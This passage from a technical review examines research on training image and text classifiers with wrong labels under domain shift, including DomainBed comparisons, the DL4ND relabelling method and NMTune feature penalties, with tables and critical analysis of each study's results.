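Sanyal and colleagues then tested whether the reversal occurs in deep networks. They used satellite photographs with five labels, such as military facility or place of worship, and selected the training set so that the region matched the label in 90% of the pictures. They also corrupted each label with a probability of 50%. With five classes, the true label is still the most common if the wrong labels are spread evenly. The OOD test set contained pictures taken later, without the artificial link between region and label.

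They fine-tuned about 400 networks pre-trained on ImageNet, with different architectures, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay, and compared ID with OOD accuracy:

| Training data | Networks compared | Relation of ID to OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regional link, correct labels | those that fitted every label | positive |
| Regional link, noisy labels | those that fitted every label | negative |
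| Regional link, noisy labels | those that did not fit every label | positive, but weaker than with correct labels |
| No regional link, noisy labels | separate runs | close to zero |

The negative relation therefore appeared only when the data had both faults and the networks had fitted the noise. It turned positive again among networks whose training stopped early enough, but this group also included narrower networks and ones with stronger regularisation. The comparison shows that fitting the noise matters, but it does not separate the effect of early stopping from that of other ways to avoid fitting the noise. We also cannot tell from the sign of the relation which group had the higher OOD accuracy.

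A version of ColoredMNIST gave a similar result. Networks of different widths fitted all the training labels, and the relation was positive at low noise rates and negative at high ones.

These results complicate Salaudeen and colleagues' test of benchmarks for spurious correlations, which a dataset fails if the relation is strongly positive. The spurious link in the satellite data stayed the same throughout, but the relation changed sign with the label noise and with how fully the networks had fitted it. A benchmark could therefore pass or fail depending on how long the models were trained.

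### Whether more data helps

Qiao and Low expect more data to reduce the harm from wrong labels. In their theorem, the threshold for favouring the spurious classifier is proportional to $n$. At 25% noise, increasing the number of pictures from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the threshold from $5C$ to $50C$, because there are ten times as many correctly labelled minority birds to memorise. In their simulation, more data reduced error in every group despite the noise. They also prove that with unlimited data and a noise rate below 50%, the best ERM solution still predicts the true classes.

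Sanyal and colleagues, however, found that larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy in a simulation with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. With correct labels, larger training sets raised both. A larger noisy dataset contains more wrong labels, and the classifier used more nuisance features to fit them.

The results disagree mainly because the test data change in different ways. Qiao and Low change the proportions of the groups and draw the nuisance features from the same distribution as in training, so the weights left over from memorisation add random errors in both directions. Sanyal and colleagues move every nuisance feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, so the errors all point the same way. In the example with 100 nuisance weights of 0.1, this shift lowers a score by 2.5, whereas the ordinary variation of the features in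 their simulation would typically change it by about 0.3 in either direction. Their simulation also has no spurious feature, so additional data cannot help in the way Qiao and Low describe, by supplying more examples that contradict the shortcut.

The shift in this simulation is unusually harmful because Sanyal and colleagues chose its direction after training, separately for each classifier. When they turned it away from this worst direction, the negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy weakened, and it became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. In 299 dimensions, a random direction is usually within a few degrees of perpendicular to the worst one. A new camera or a new lake would therefore probably do less damage than the simulation suggests, unless the change is linked to the features that the classifier used for memorisation. The satellite experiment shows that a negative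 relation can arise without a shift designed against each network. But it varied the networks and their training, not the amount of data, so the evidence that more data makes OOD accuracy worse comes from the linear simulation.

Even there, the harm should eventually stop as the dataset grows, if the number of features stays fixed. Nuisance features do not predict the label of a new example, so with enough examples per feature their best weights approach zero. More data may not help if the capacity to memorise grows with it. Bayat and colleagues prove such a case with correct labels, in which the classifier still fits every training example and predicts new ones from the spurious feature alone as the dataset grows without limit. Their proof requires that the spurious feature is strong enough and that the examples have enough individual details to remain easy to tell apart.

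## Which methods hold up when wrong labels and domain shift occur together?

Penalties that hinder memorisation have helped on coloured digits with wrong labels, but not reliably on natural images. Qiao and Low added symmetric noise to the training labels and compared empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with several methods designed for new domains. They used DomainBed's usual search of 20 hyperparameter settings in each of three trials.

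### Coloured digits with added noise

Their version of ColoredMNIST keeps the usual colour rules and tests on the reversed domain, but they start with correct labels and then add label noise of up to 25%. GroupDRO, one of the methods in the next table, concentrates training on the domain or group with the highest loss. The table's last column is the share of wrong training labels that the network had fitted by the end of training.

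| Method | No noise | 10% noise | 25% noise | Wrong labels fitted at 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1% | 77.8% | 39.5% | 74.5% |
| Mixup | 97.3% | 82.3% | 24.7% | 77.7% |
| CORAL | 97.1% | 77.3% | 37.2% | not reported |
| GroupDRO | 97.3% | 84.5% | 48.3% | 54.5% |
| V-REx | 96.7% | 84.1% | 57.8% | 41.2% |
| IRM | 96.8% | 86.5% | 73.2% | 26.8% |

With correct labels, colour does not visibly hurt accuracy, and the methods perform equally well. At 25% label noise, accuracy falls by 58 points for ERM and 24 for IRM, and the methods that fitted fewer wrong labels are more accurate. This would be expected if memorisation makes the colour shortcut viable. However, IRM's score is uncertain, with a standard error of 9.1 points over three trials.

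CORAL does no better than ERM, probably because red and green digits are about equally common in both training domains. Matching the domains' features therefore does not discourage the classifier from using colour.

These scores depend on oracle selection, in which Qiao and Low used a small labelled sample from the test distribution to choose models. Someone without labels from the new domain might not find the good IRM networks, as happened with training-domain validation in the original DomainBed study.

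### Waterbirds and CelebA

On photographs, IRM and V-REx lost their clear advantage. For these tests Qiao and Low used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and chose the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Every method could use the four groups of Waterbirds as separate environments, the term for training subsets that a method treats as domains. Worst-group accuracy fell steeply for all of them:

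| Method | No noise | 10% noise | 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.7% | 61.4% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 88.0% | 56.9% | 50.4% |
| GroupDRO | 84.9% | 61.9% | 47.7% |
| IRM | 87.0% | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| V-REx | 87.4% | 59.2% | 46.8% |

The drop is suspiciously large. ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds also fell, from 91.9% to 63.6% at 10% noise. On CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images, it fell from 93.5% to 67.2%. When Qiao and Low divided the same images into two environments instead of four, it fell only from 91.9% to 76.2%. Randomly flipping 10% of labels should not reduce accuracy this much on such a large dataset, and the number of environments should not matter so much.

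Noise in the test labels would explain the pattern. Suppose that a program flips each label with probability $\eta$ once for every environment, and that it does this to the test pictures too. With $k$ environments and two classes, a classifier whose true accuracy is $a$ would then score

$$\tfrac12 + (1-2\eta)^k\big(a-\tfrac12\big)$$

The next table compares ERM's reported average accuracies with the values this formula gives, with $a$ set to the noise-free score. The plus sign marks the versions with two environments.

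| Dataset | Environments | 10% noise: reported | Formula | 25% noise: reported | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 4 | 67.2% | 67.8% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| CelebA+ | 2 | 76.2% | 76.8% | 60.3% | 60.5% |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 63.6% | 67.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |
| Waterbirds+ | 2 | 73.5% | 75.8% | 55.7% | 60.1% |

The formula comes within 0.6 points of every CelebA score. It leaves a few points unexplained on Waterbirds, where the training set is small and the noise is more likely to harm the classifier itself. Qiao and Low write that they added noise only to the training environments, so the match may be a coincidence, and one would have to check their code to know. If the formula is right, scoring against flipped labels accounts for about 22 of the 25 points that ERM lost in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 10% noise. Such scoring would also shrink real differences between methods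 to 41% of their size at 10% noise and 6% at 25%, so a near-tie at 25% would be weak evidence that the methods perform equally well.

Other evidence suggests that IRM had less benefit on Waterbirds+. With 25% label noise, IRM fitted 38.7% of the wrong labels and ERM 35.1%, so the penalty did not reduce memorisation. Qiao and Low attribute ERM's low figure to early stopping and pre-training. They add that the strength of the shortcut differs by less than two percentage points between Waterbirds+ environments, compared with ten in ColoredMNIST, so IRM and V-REx have little difference to detect.

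No method stands out on CelebA either. V-REx beats ERM by 4.5 points on CelebA+ at 10% noise but trails it by 5.0 at 25%. For the version with four environments, the paper's two tables disagree about which scores belong to Mixup, GroupDRO and IRM, so only the ERM and V-REx figures are reliable.

The search also covered only 20 settings. GroupDRO scored well below its published results on Waterbirds and CelebA, which Qiao and Low take as a sign that the search missed the good ones. A broader search could reorder methods that are only a few points apart.

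### New domains with random noise

To test domain shift, Qiao and Low held out each domain in turn and used 20% of that domain's labelled images to choose the model. The next table shows average accuracy (%) at 10% and 25% label noise.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.0 / 74.5 | 75.0 / 71.9 | 62.2 / 54.9 | 52.1 / 48.5 |
| Mixup | 83.6 / 75.2 | 75.5 / 71.9 | 63.9 / 57.5 | 53.2 / 51.3 |
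| GroupDRO | 82.4 / 74.7 | 75.1 / 71.2 | 61.3 / 54.1 | 51.8 / 50.6 |
| IRM | 80.4 / 71.0 | 74.6 / 70.3 | 61.2 / 53.9 | 48.3 / 44.4 |
| V-REx | 81.4 / 73.5 | 75.0 / 71.8 | 60.6 / 53.0 | 48.3 / 48.9 |

These scores cannot have the suspected fault of flipped test labels. Mixup was 96.3% accurate on PACS photographs at 10% noise and 90.5% at 25%, which would be impossible if the test labels had been flipped at those rates.

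Mixup has the highest score or ties for it in every column. ERM usually comes next, though GroupDRO averages slightly higher than ERM at 25% noise. Mixup had the lowest score on the coloured digits, so success on that dataset did not predict success in these tests. IRM scores below ERM in all eight comparisons. On PACS at 25% noise, it falls behind mainly on sketches (56.4% against 69.3%) and beats ERM by 2.6 points on photographs.

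In a further test on PACS, CORAL scored 82.6% at the lower noise rate and 75.9% at the higher one, 0.6 and 1.4 points above ERM. Fish, which aligns the domains' gradients instead of their features, scored 83.1% and 77.0%. Both methods beat Mixup at the higher noise rate. A feature regulariser can therefore still help when some labels are wrong, but this evidence comes from one dataset and the gain is about a point.

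### Scoring familiar and new domains together

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on both the training domains and the omitted one. They call the combined task *noise-aware generalisation*. A method that raises accuracy on sketches and lowers it on photographs would score well in a leave-one-domain-out test on sketches, but would be a poor choice for a classifier that must handle both.

Three of their datasets contain real label errors: VLCS, PACS and CHAMMI-CP, a very noisy collection of cell images from repeated experiments in one laboratory. They added wrong labels to Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, mostly by relabelling images as a class they judged easy to confuse with the original, such as bobcat as coyote. They also tested symmetric noise on Office-Home. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for every dataset except the cell images, which can have five colour channels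 and needed a different network.

Label noise is spread unevenly across VLCS. By their count, it affects 60% of the pictures from LabelMe, 43% from SUN09, 14% from VOC2007 and one picture out of 1,415 from Caltech. Most of these pictures show a second class that the label omits, such as a street scene labelled "person" that also contains cars. Such a label is incomplete rather than false, and a network may still learn which object the annotators of each collection tended to name.

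The ranking of methods on clean data did not always stay the same when label noise was added. SAGM, a variant of SAM for domain shift, minimises the ordinary loss, the loss at SAM's shifted weights, and the gap between the two. The next table compares its OOD accuracy with that of ERM and ERM++, a strengthened version of ERM.

| Dataset and method | No noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
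| Office-Home, ERM | 65.6% | 59.6% | 46.6% |
| Office-Home, SAGM | 69.1% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| Office-Home, ERM++ | 71.7% | 65.8% | 52.3% |
| TerraIncognita, ERM | 46.3% | not reported | 33.8% |
| TerraIncognita, SAGM | 51.3% | 40.4% | 30.9% |
| TerraIncognita, ERM++ | 47.5% | 45.0% | 30.6% |

On Office-Home, the methods rank in the same order with and without label noise. On TerraIncognita, SAGM leads ERM++ by 3.8 points with the original labels but trails it by 4.6 at 20% noise. At 40%, plain ERM beats both by about three points, although it was the weakest of the three without noise. In-distribution accuracy does not show this change, since SAGM still leads ERM by 3.4 points on that measure. Wang and colleagues do not report variation between runs, so the exact margins are uncertain.

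The real-noise datasets also differ in how ID and OOD accuracy are related. Across ERM and nine methods or combinations of methods for new domains, the correlation between the two, calculated from the published averages, is $+0.89$ on VLCS but $-0.91$ on CHAMMI-CP. On CHAMMI-CP, MIRO has the highest OOD accuracy of the ten (46.6%, compared with 42.5% for ERM) and the lowest ID accuracy (65.5%, compared with 77.1%). Sanyal and colleagues also found a negative correlation for networks that fit noisy labels. But VLCS and CHAMMI-CP differ in many ways besides their noise, so the comparison only suggests that noise explains the difference.

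### Why noise detectors reject hard domains

It seems natural to combine a method for new domains with one that finds wrong labels. UNICON, a method of the second kind, splits the training pictures into a clean and a suspicious set, with equal numbers of clean pictures from each class. It then trains two networks that treat the suspicious pictures as unlabelled, with a contrastive loss as well. To judge a label, it measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label and the network's prediction. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the label, this equals

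$$\frac12\left[\log_2\frac{2}{1+p} + p\,\log_2\frac{2p}{1+p} + 1 - p\right]$$

The divergence score depends only on $p$, falling from 1 when $p=0$ to 0 when $p=1$. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a correctly labelled dog in an unfamiliar style has $p=0.51$ and a picture mislabelled "dog" has $p=0.52$, so both score 0.30. If the network learns a whole domain slowly, the detector can reject most of that domain's examples.

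This happened on VLCS, where UNICON took most of its clean set from LabelMe and marked most of SUN09 as noisy, even though Wang and colleagues counted a larger share of faulty labels in LabelMe. The next table shows their results from adding UNICON to SAGM combined with SWAD, a weight-averaging method.

| Method | VLCS, ID | VLCS, OOD | CHAMMI-CP, ID | CHAMMI-CP, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGM and SWAD | 91.4% | 87.7% | 78.3% | 41.5% |
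| With UNICON | 87.8% | 82.8% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| With UNICON, balanced by domain | 89.3% | 86.8% | 77.0% | 46.3% |

UNICON lowered OOD accuracy on VLCS by 4.9 points. Selecting the same share of images from every domain recovered 4.0 of those points, so most of the loss came from selecting unevenly across domains. On the cell images, whose domains are more alike, UNICON raised OOD accuracy even without this balancing.

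Methods that keep every training image avoid this selection problem. Used alone on VLCS, the early-learning penalty of Liu and colleagues raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy to 82.3%, compared with 84.6% for ERM. Combined with SWAD, it reached 92.0% ID and 87.9% OOD, better than SWAD alone on both, so combining the two kinds of method can work.

### Relabelling across domains

Wang and colleagues propose DL4ND, short for Domain Labels for Noise Detection. It is a relabelling method, not a feature regulariser, but it relies on the features to choose the new labels. It works in four steps:

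- Train briefly with ERM or a method for new domains, before the network starts to memorise.
- Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the losses, which divides the pictures into a low-loss and a high-loss group. Labels in the low-loss group stay as they are.
- For each class $c$ and domain $i$, average the features of the low-loss pictures to obtain a prototype $\bar g_{c,i}$.
- Give each high-loss picture the class of the nearest prototype from a different domain, then continue training.

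For a picture $x$ from domain $i$, the new label is

$$\hat y = \arg\min_{c}\;\min_{j\neq i}\; d\big(\phi(x),\, \bar g_{c,j}\big)$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance. The label may stay the same, so a correctly labelled picture from a hard domain can remain in training unchanged.

Suppose the training domains are photographs and ink drawings, and a photograph of a duck on a lawn is wrongly labelled "landbird". Because of the grass, its features might lie at distance 0.20 from the prototype of photographed landbirds and 0.30 from that of photographed waterbirds, so a comparison within the domain would confirm the wrong label. The drawings have no grass, so the distances to their prototypes depend more on the bird's shape, and might be 0.50 for waterbirds and 0.60 for landbirds. DL4ND uses only the distances to the drawings' prototypes, so it changes the label to "waterbird". It would fail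 if the drawings also showed every landbird on grass, because the grass in the photograph would then bring the duck closer to the drawn landbirds too.

The method requires a domain label for each picture and at least two domains that share their classes. It also treats the labels in the low-loss group as correct, so a wrong label that the network has already learned stays in place and shifts the prototype for its class.

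Wang and colleagues first tested the idea on handwritten digits at four rotations, with 30% of the labels swapped within four pairs of similar digits. When they formed each group's prototype by averaging all its pictures, digits of another class were often as close to it as rotated digits of the right class. Discarding these ambiguous pictures would have removed over 20% of the support vectors, the examples that determine the boundary of a simple classifier. The two kinds of digit separated when the prototypes were averaged from low-loss pictures only. DL4ND brought the share of correct labels to 98.1%, compared with 75.7% for a version that compared pictures within their own domain and averaged all of them. OOD accuracy rose from 87.9% to 97.8%.

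### Gains and losses of DL4ND

The next table shows accuracy in per cent without and with DL4ND. The first three rows have real faults and the others asymmetric noise.

| Dataset and noise | SAGM, ID | SAGM, OOD | ERM++, ID | ERM++, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.3 → 97.3 | 85.3 → 88.8 | 96.7 → 96.5 | 89.2 → 90.1 |
| VLCS | 91.0 → 91.9 | 87.2 → 88.4 | 90.9 → 95.4 | 86.6 → 89.0 |
| CHAMMI-CP | 77.1 → 76.2 | 41.2 → 46.6 | 72.5 → 72.9 | 44.6 → 44.3 |
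| Office-Home, 20% | 76.7 → 81.4 | 64.0 → 66.6 | 78.5 → 76.6 | 65.8 → 68.6 |
| Office-Home, 40% | 62.0 → 69.3 | 52.0 → 55.0 | 63.1 → 62.7 | 52.3 → 56.4 |
| TerraIncognita, 20% | 78.2 → 77.1 | 40.4 → 43.5 | 75.9 → 73.0 | 45.0 → 43.2 |
| TerraIncognita, 40% | 56.4 → 58.7 | 30.9 → 32.8 | 56.1 → 57.0 | 30.6 → 37.5 |
| DomainNet, 40% | 43.6 → 52.8 | 26.9 → 35.6 | 42.4 → 51.1 | 28.9 → 36.2 |

Adding DL4ND raises out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy in 14 of the 16 comparisons and in-distribution accuracy in 10. It fails most clearly when added to ERM++ on TerraIncognita at 20% label noise, where it lowers both. On Office-Home with 60% symmetric label noise, it raises the OOD accuracy of each of three base methods by 9 to 12 points.

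Better labels also made the choice of base method less important. On Office-Home at 40% noise, ERM trailed SAGM by 5.4 points OOD without DL4ND and by 0.9 with it. But correcting the labels did not fully offset the noise. ERM with DL4ND reached 54.1%, compared with 65.6% on the original labels.

On the synthetic noise, DL4ND is compared with base methods that do nothing about wrong labels. Another relabelling method might have gained as much at 40% noise, so the best evidence that comparing across domains helps comes from the ablations. The next table gives the percentage ID and OOD accuracy of DL4ND and three reduced versions.

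| Version | VLCS, SAGM and SWAD | VLCS, ERM++ | CHAMMI-CP, SAGM and SWAD | CHAMMI-CP, ERM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.9 / 88.6 | 95.3 / 89.0 | 76.6 / 47.3 | 72.9 / 44.3 |
| Discards pictures instead of relabelling | 88.5 / 87.2 | 89.5 / 88.8 | 70.9 / 47.2 | 72.5 / 45.4 |
| Compares within the same domain | 88.6 / 87.8 | 89.5 / 87.6 | 68.5 / 49.0 | 69.7 / 47.3 |
| Averages all pictures for prototypes | 88.2 / 87.0 | 93.5 / 87.7 | 73.6 / 45.8 | 68.9 / 43.4 |

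On VLCS, comparing across domains raises OOD accuracy by 0.8 and 1.4 points, and ID accuracy by more. On the cell images, it lowers OOD accuracy by 1.7 and 3.0 points but raises ID accuracy by 8.1 and 3.2. The argument about shortcuts does not explain this result, because it implies that the benefit should be largest in new domains. Comparing across domains also makes the new labels more accurate, at least on TerraIncognita with 40% noise, where 74.3% of relabelled pictures get the correct class, compared with 64.3% when comparing within a domain.

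DL4ND can also be sensitive to the length of the initial training. On TerraIncognita with 20% noise, SAGM with DL4ND reached 41.2%, 43.5% and 41.4% OOD after 1,000, 1,200 and 1,500 steps. The main results use the 1,200-step score. With either of the other lengths, the gain over SAGM alone would have been about one point instead of three. On PACS, 600 and 1,000 steps worked about equally well, but 300 steps gave no gain. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the length on a validation set, which would also contain wrong labels unless someone checked it.

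### Newer methods and benchmarks

Independent tests of DL4ND are hard to find. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, test on PACS with 25% label noise, as Qiao and Low did, but omit DL4ND from their review of earlier work. Their method freezes a trained network, trains a separate classifier on the features at each of several depths, and combines the predictions. Classifiers trained on early-layer features are less accurate but fit fewer wrong labels. In the experiment that motivates the method, the combined classifiers were 83.2% accurate on a new domain. Treating low-confidence pictures as unlabelled raised this to 85.2% and cut the share of wrong labels fitted from 10% to 8%. These figures are not directly comparable with ERM's four-domain average of 74.5%.

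Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe A3W, a feature regulariser built for both wrong labels and domain shift, in *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization*. For each class, CLIP's text encoder turns a short description into a fixed vector, or anchor. Training pulls each picture's features towards the anchor for its label and gives less weight to pictures whose features lie far from it. A duck mislabelled "landbird" should start far from the "landbird" anchor and so have little influence, whereas a detector that discards pictures would remove it altogether. However, the duck's weight could rise if the network gradually moves its features towards the wrong anchor.

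Dai and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than existing methods for new domains, on several datasets and at several noise levels. Part of the gain may come from what CLIP learned from captioned pictures, knowledge that an ImageNet network trained with ERM lacks. Replacing the anchors with fixed random vectors would show how much the language contributes. The paper shares an author with the study by Lu and Wang, so the two are not independent evidence.

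*Mitigating Label Noise using Prompt-Based Hyperbolic Meta-Learning in Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2024) introduces a harder benchmark, in which the test domain also contains classes absent from training. It uses PACS and a set of digits in four styles, with symmetric noise at 20%, 50% and 80% and asymmetric noise at 50%. The asymmetric noise moves labels more often between classes whose names are similar in meaning, as measured by a language model, such as from "horse" to "dog". But annotators confuse classes that look alike, and classes with similar names may not. Which classes look alike can also change from photographs to sketches, so this noise may miss mistakes that depend on the domain.

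## Can features learned from wrong labels be repaired after pre-training?

Wrong labels can occur in pre-training data as well as in the training data for the task itself, because many networks are pre-trained on web data that nobody has fully checked. Someone who downloads such a network usually cannot correct those labels and often cannot afford to retrain it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, call this problem *noisy model learning*. They measured the damage in networks whose pre-training noise they controlled, then proposed feature penalties to reduce that damage without changing the network itself.

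### What noisy pre-training does

They pre-trained ResNet-50 networks on two datasets. In ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, they randomly changed a share of the labels to other classes. YFCC15M contains about 15 million captioned photographs, and a network trained on it learns to match pictures with captions, as CLIP does. The captions serve as labels, so they added noise by swapping captions between randomly chosen pictures. The rates of added noise were 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, but ImageNet contains some wrong labels even at 0%.

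They then froze each network and used linear probing to test its features on *downstream* tasks, the tasks a pre-trained network is later used for. To measure ID accuracy, they trained and tested a final layer on each of 14 datasets, which included flowers, cars, textures and satellite images. To measure OOD accuracy, they trained the final layer on one of four DomainNet styles, either photographs or sketches, and tested it on the other three. For the YFCC15M networks, they also trained a final layer on ImageNet and tested it on six ImageNet variants. The downstream labels had no added noise.

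Average in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose when 5% or 10% of the pre-training labels were wrong, and fell with more noise. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy fell with any noise, and kept falling as noise increased. Testing only on ID data would therefore have made a few wrong labels look useful. Accuracy on the pre-training task itself also fell, from 80.0% to 79.2% on ImageNet's validation images at 5% noise, and to 73.1% at 30%.

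### Two measures of the features

To explain this, Chen and colleagues looked at the singular values of the features, the pattern strengths that Xue and colleagues used to analyse contrastive pre-training. If a downstream dataset's features have singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_D$, and $s_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$ is a pattern's share of the total, their two measures are

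$$\text{SVE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{D} s_i \log s_i, \qquad \text{LSVR} = -\log s_1$$

The *singular value entropy* (SVE) is high when many patterns have similar strength. The *largest singular value ratio* (LSVR) depends only on the strongest pattern. Its name is misleading, because the minus sign makes it higher when the largest singular value has a smaller share. Three small spectra show how the measures behave:

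| Singular values | Share of the largest | SVE | LSVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.09 | 0.51 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 40% | 1.28 | 0.92 |
| 6, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 60% | 1.11 | 0.51 |

Noisy pre-training changed the features in roughly the same way as the step from the first row to the second. The largest singular value shrank and the spectrum became flatter, so both measures rose. LSVR rises with noise according to the paper's text, but drops according to a figure caption. The formula supports the text, since LSVR increases as the largest singular value shrinks.

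Chen and colleagues suggest that a little noise makes the network use more dimensions of its features, which helps it separate the classes of a new task, but that with more noise the extra dimensions mostly hold memorised errors. This is plausible, but it means that entropy can rise whether ID accuracy improves or worsens, so someone with a single downloaded network could not tell from its entropy whether the noise had helped.

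LSVR has a simpler relation to OOD accuracy, which was lower when LSVR was higher. But noise changed both, so the correlation does not show that a weaker dominant pattern lowers accuracy. Chen and colleagues rely here on an earlier paper by a different group, *Transferability vs. Discriminability* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which found that the patterns with the largest singular values matter most for transfer between domains.

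### The three penalties of NMTune

The method, NMTune, puts two small trainable layers on top of the frozen network. They turn the old features $F$ into new features $Z$, which feed the final classification layer. It needs only the network's features as input, so it also works when a company sells access to a model without releasing the weights. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\left(\left\lVert \frac{F}{\lVert F\rVert} - \frac{Z}{\lVert Z\rVert}\right\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac1D\sum_{i\neq j} C(Z)_{ij}^2 \;-\; \frac{\sigma_1(Z)}{\sum_j\sigma_j(Z)}\right)$$

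with $\lambda = 0.01$, where $C(Z)$ is the covariance matrix of the new features.

Like MIRO's penalty, the first keeps the new features close to the old ones, but it acts on added layers instead of the network. The second penalises pairs of features that vary together. If two features both respond to webbed feet, for example, one has to change, which should spread the information over more dimensions and raise the entropy. The third rewards a larger share for the largest singular value, which lowers LSVR.

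The second and third penalties conflict, because a spectrum with one dominant value cannot also be flat, but training can still make progress on both. In the third row of the table, the dominant value has the same share as in the first row, but the other values are more even, so the entropy is slightly higher. Features can also be uncorrelated without being equally strong, so the second penalty does not rule out a dominant feature.

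There is also a less useful way to satisfy both. As the formulas are written, adding a constant to a feature across all pictures can change the singular values without changing the covariance. For example, four pictures with the feature vectors $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ give two singular values of 2. Adding 3 to the first feature of every picture raises the larger one to 6.3 and its share from 50% to 76%, while the covariance stays the same. This shift cannot help tell the pictures apart, and the final layer can cancel it by adjusting its constant term. The consistency penalty limits such shifts, but a lower third penalty is not in itself evidence of better features.

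*Transferability vs. Discriminability* proposes the opposite penalty, which reduces the largest singular values so that weaker patterns gain influence and the classes become easier to separate. The two proposals address different problems, since the 2019 method corrects a side effect of domain-adversarial training, which had made features transferable but classes harder to separate. But if the 2019 analysis is right, NMTune's third penalty should reduce ID accuracy somewhat.

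An ablation on the 14 ID datasets supports this. With the ImageNet network that had no added noise, the two new layers reached 73.96% accuracy without any penalty. The singular-value penalty alone lowered this to 72.21%. Consistency alone gave 74.16%, decorrelation alone 74.41%, and the two together 74.74%. Adding the singular-value penalty to those two raised accuracy to 75.06%, so it helped only in combination. Chen and colleagues report no such ablation for OOD accuracy, which the singular-value penalty is meant to improve.

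### The added layers and the penalties

NMTune may beat linear probing because of its penalties or only because it trains more layers. To test this, Chen and colleagues also trained the two layers without the penalties. They used five large vision networks pre-trained on datasets that probably contain wrong labels: JFT-300M (Google's collection of 300 million labelled pictures), ImageNet-21K (a larger ImageNet) and LAION-2B (two billion captioned web pictures). The next table gives OOD accuracy on DomainNet.

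| Network and pre-training data | Linear probing | Layers alone | NMTune | Gain from layers | Gain from penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3, JFT-300M | 44.13% | 45.95% | 46.84% | 1.82 | 0.89 |
| ResNetv2-152x2, ImageNet-21K | 40.82% | 41.73% | 42.42% | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet-21K | 50.88% | 51.21% | 52.35% | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| ConvNext-L, LAION-2B | 66.86% | 68.43% | 70.30% | 1.57 | 1.87 |
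| ViT-L, LAION-2B | 66.89% | 69.50% | 70.47% | 2.61 | 0.97 |

For ViT-L, a vision transformer trained the same way as CLIP, the layers account for 2.61 of the 3.58 points. On average over the five networks, the layers add 1.4 points and the penalties add 1.1. The estimate for the layers is less reliable because Chen and colleagues trained the linear classifier with a learning rate 100 times as high and without weight decay. They used the same settings with and without the penalties, so the estimate for the penalties is more reliable.

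On the ID datasets, the penalties also add 1.1 points on average, but the layers add only 0.2. Two of these datasets, house numbers and tissue images, have identical scores in 7 of the 15 rows of detailed results, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out the tissue images changes the penalties' gain by less than 0.1 points for each network.

NMTune did worse than linear probing on Caltech101, a 102-class image dataset, with four of the five networks. Chen and colleagues suspect the singular-value penalty, which may need to act on several large singular values instead of one. The added layers are a more likely cause, because when trained without the penalties they did even worse than NMTune on all five networks. The dataset is also easy to overfit, with only about 30 training images per class.

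The same comparison on language models used GLUE, a collection of text-classification tasks, and GLUE-X, which tests the trained classifiers on text from other sources. The OOD averages on GLUE-X were:

| Language model | Linear probing | Layers alone | NMTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-L | 50.65 | 50.62 | 51.63 |
| RoBERTa-L | 44.55 | 45.22 | 47.01 |
| GPT-2 | 36.68 | 37.24 | 39.07 |
| text-ada-002 (available only through OpenAI's service) | 44.06 | 51.30 | 53.48 |

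The penalties add 1.0 to 2.2 points here. For RoBERTa-L and GPT-2, about half of the gain comes from a single task. For text-ada-002, the layers account for 7.2 of the 9.4 points gained over linear probing, so linear probing was a poor baseline. These models learned by predicting words in raw text without human labels, so the faults in their pre-training differ from mislabelled pictures.

### Repair or general improvement

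None of these large networks has a counterpart with clean pre-training data, so a gain could come from repairing noise or from penalties that help any network. The ResNet-50 networks allow a test. If the penalties repair damage, they should help more when pre-training was noisier. The ablation gives average ID accuracy for three noise rates:

| Pre-training data | Added noise | Layers alone | NMTune | Gain from penalties |
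|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0% | 73.96% | 75.06% | 1.10 |
| ImageNet-1K | 5% | 73.97% | 74.87% | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-1K | 10% | 73.13% | 74.27% | 1.14 |
| YFCC15M | 0% | 66.11% | 67.34% | 1.23 |
| YFCC15M | 5% | 66.19% | 67.44% | 1.25 |
| YFCC15M | 10% | 65.93% | 66.95% | 1.02 |

The penalties add about one point at every noise rate, so on familiar data they look like a general improvement. Chen and colleagues say that NMTune corrects the effect of noise because it makes the network with no added noise the most accurate again. The table shows this for ImageNet but not for YFCC15M, where the network with 5% noise still leads by 0.10 points. With the layers alone, the lead from noise was only 0.08 points on YFCC15M and 0.01 on ImageNet, so there was hardly any effect to correct.

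The evidence for repair is stronger in new domains, where NMTune narrowed the gap between the networks with no added noise and those with 5% noise, especially for YFCC15M. NMTune also had a lower LSVR than the layers alone, but its training objective rewards a lower LSVR, so this result does not independently confirm the explanation.

### The follow-up study

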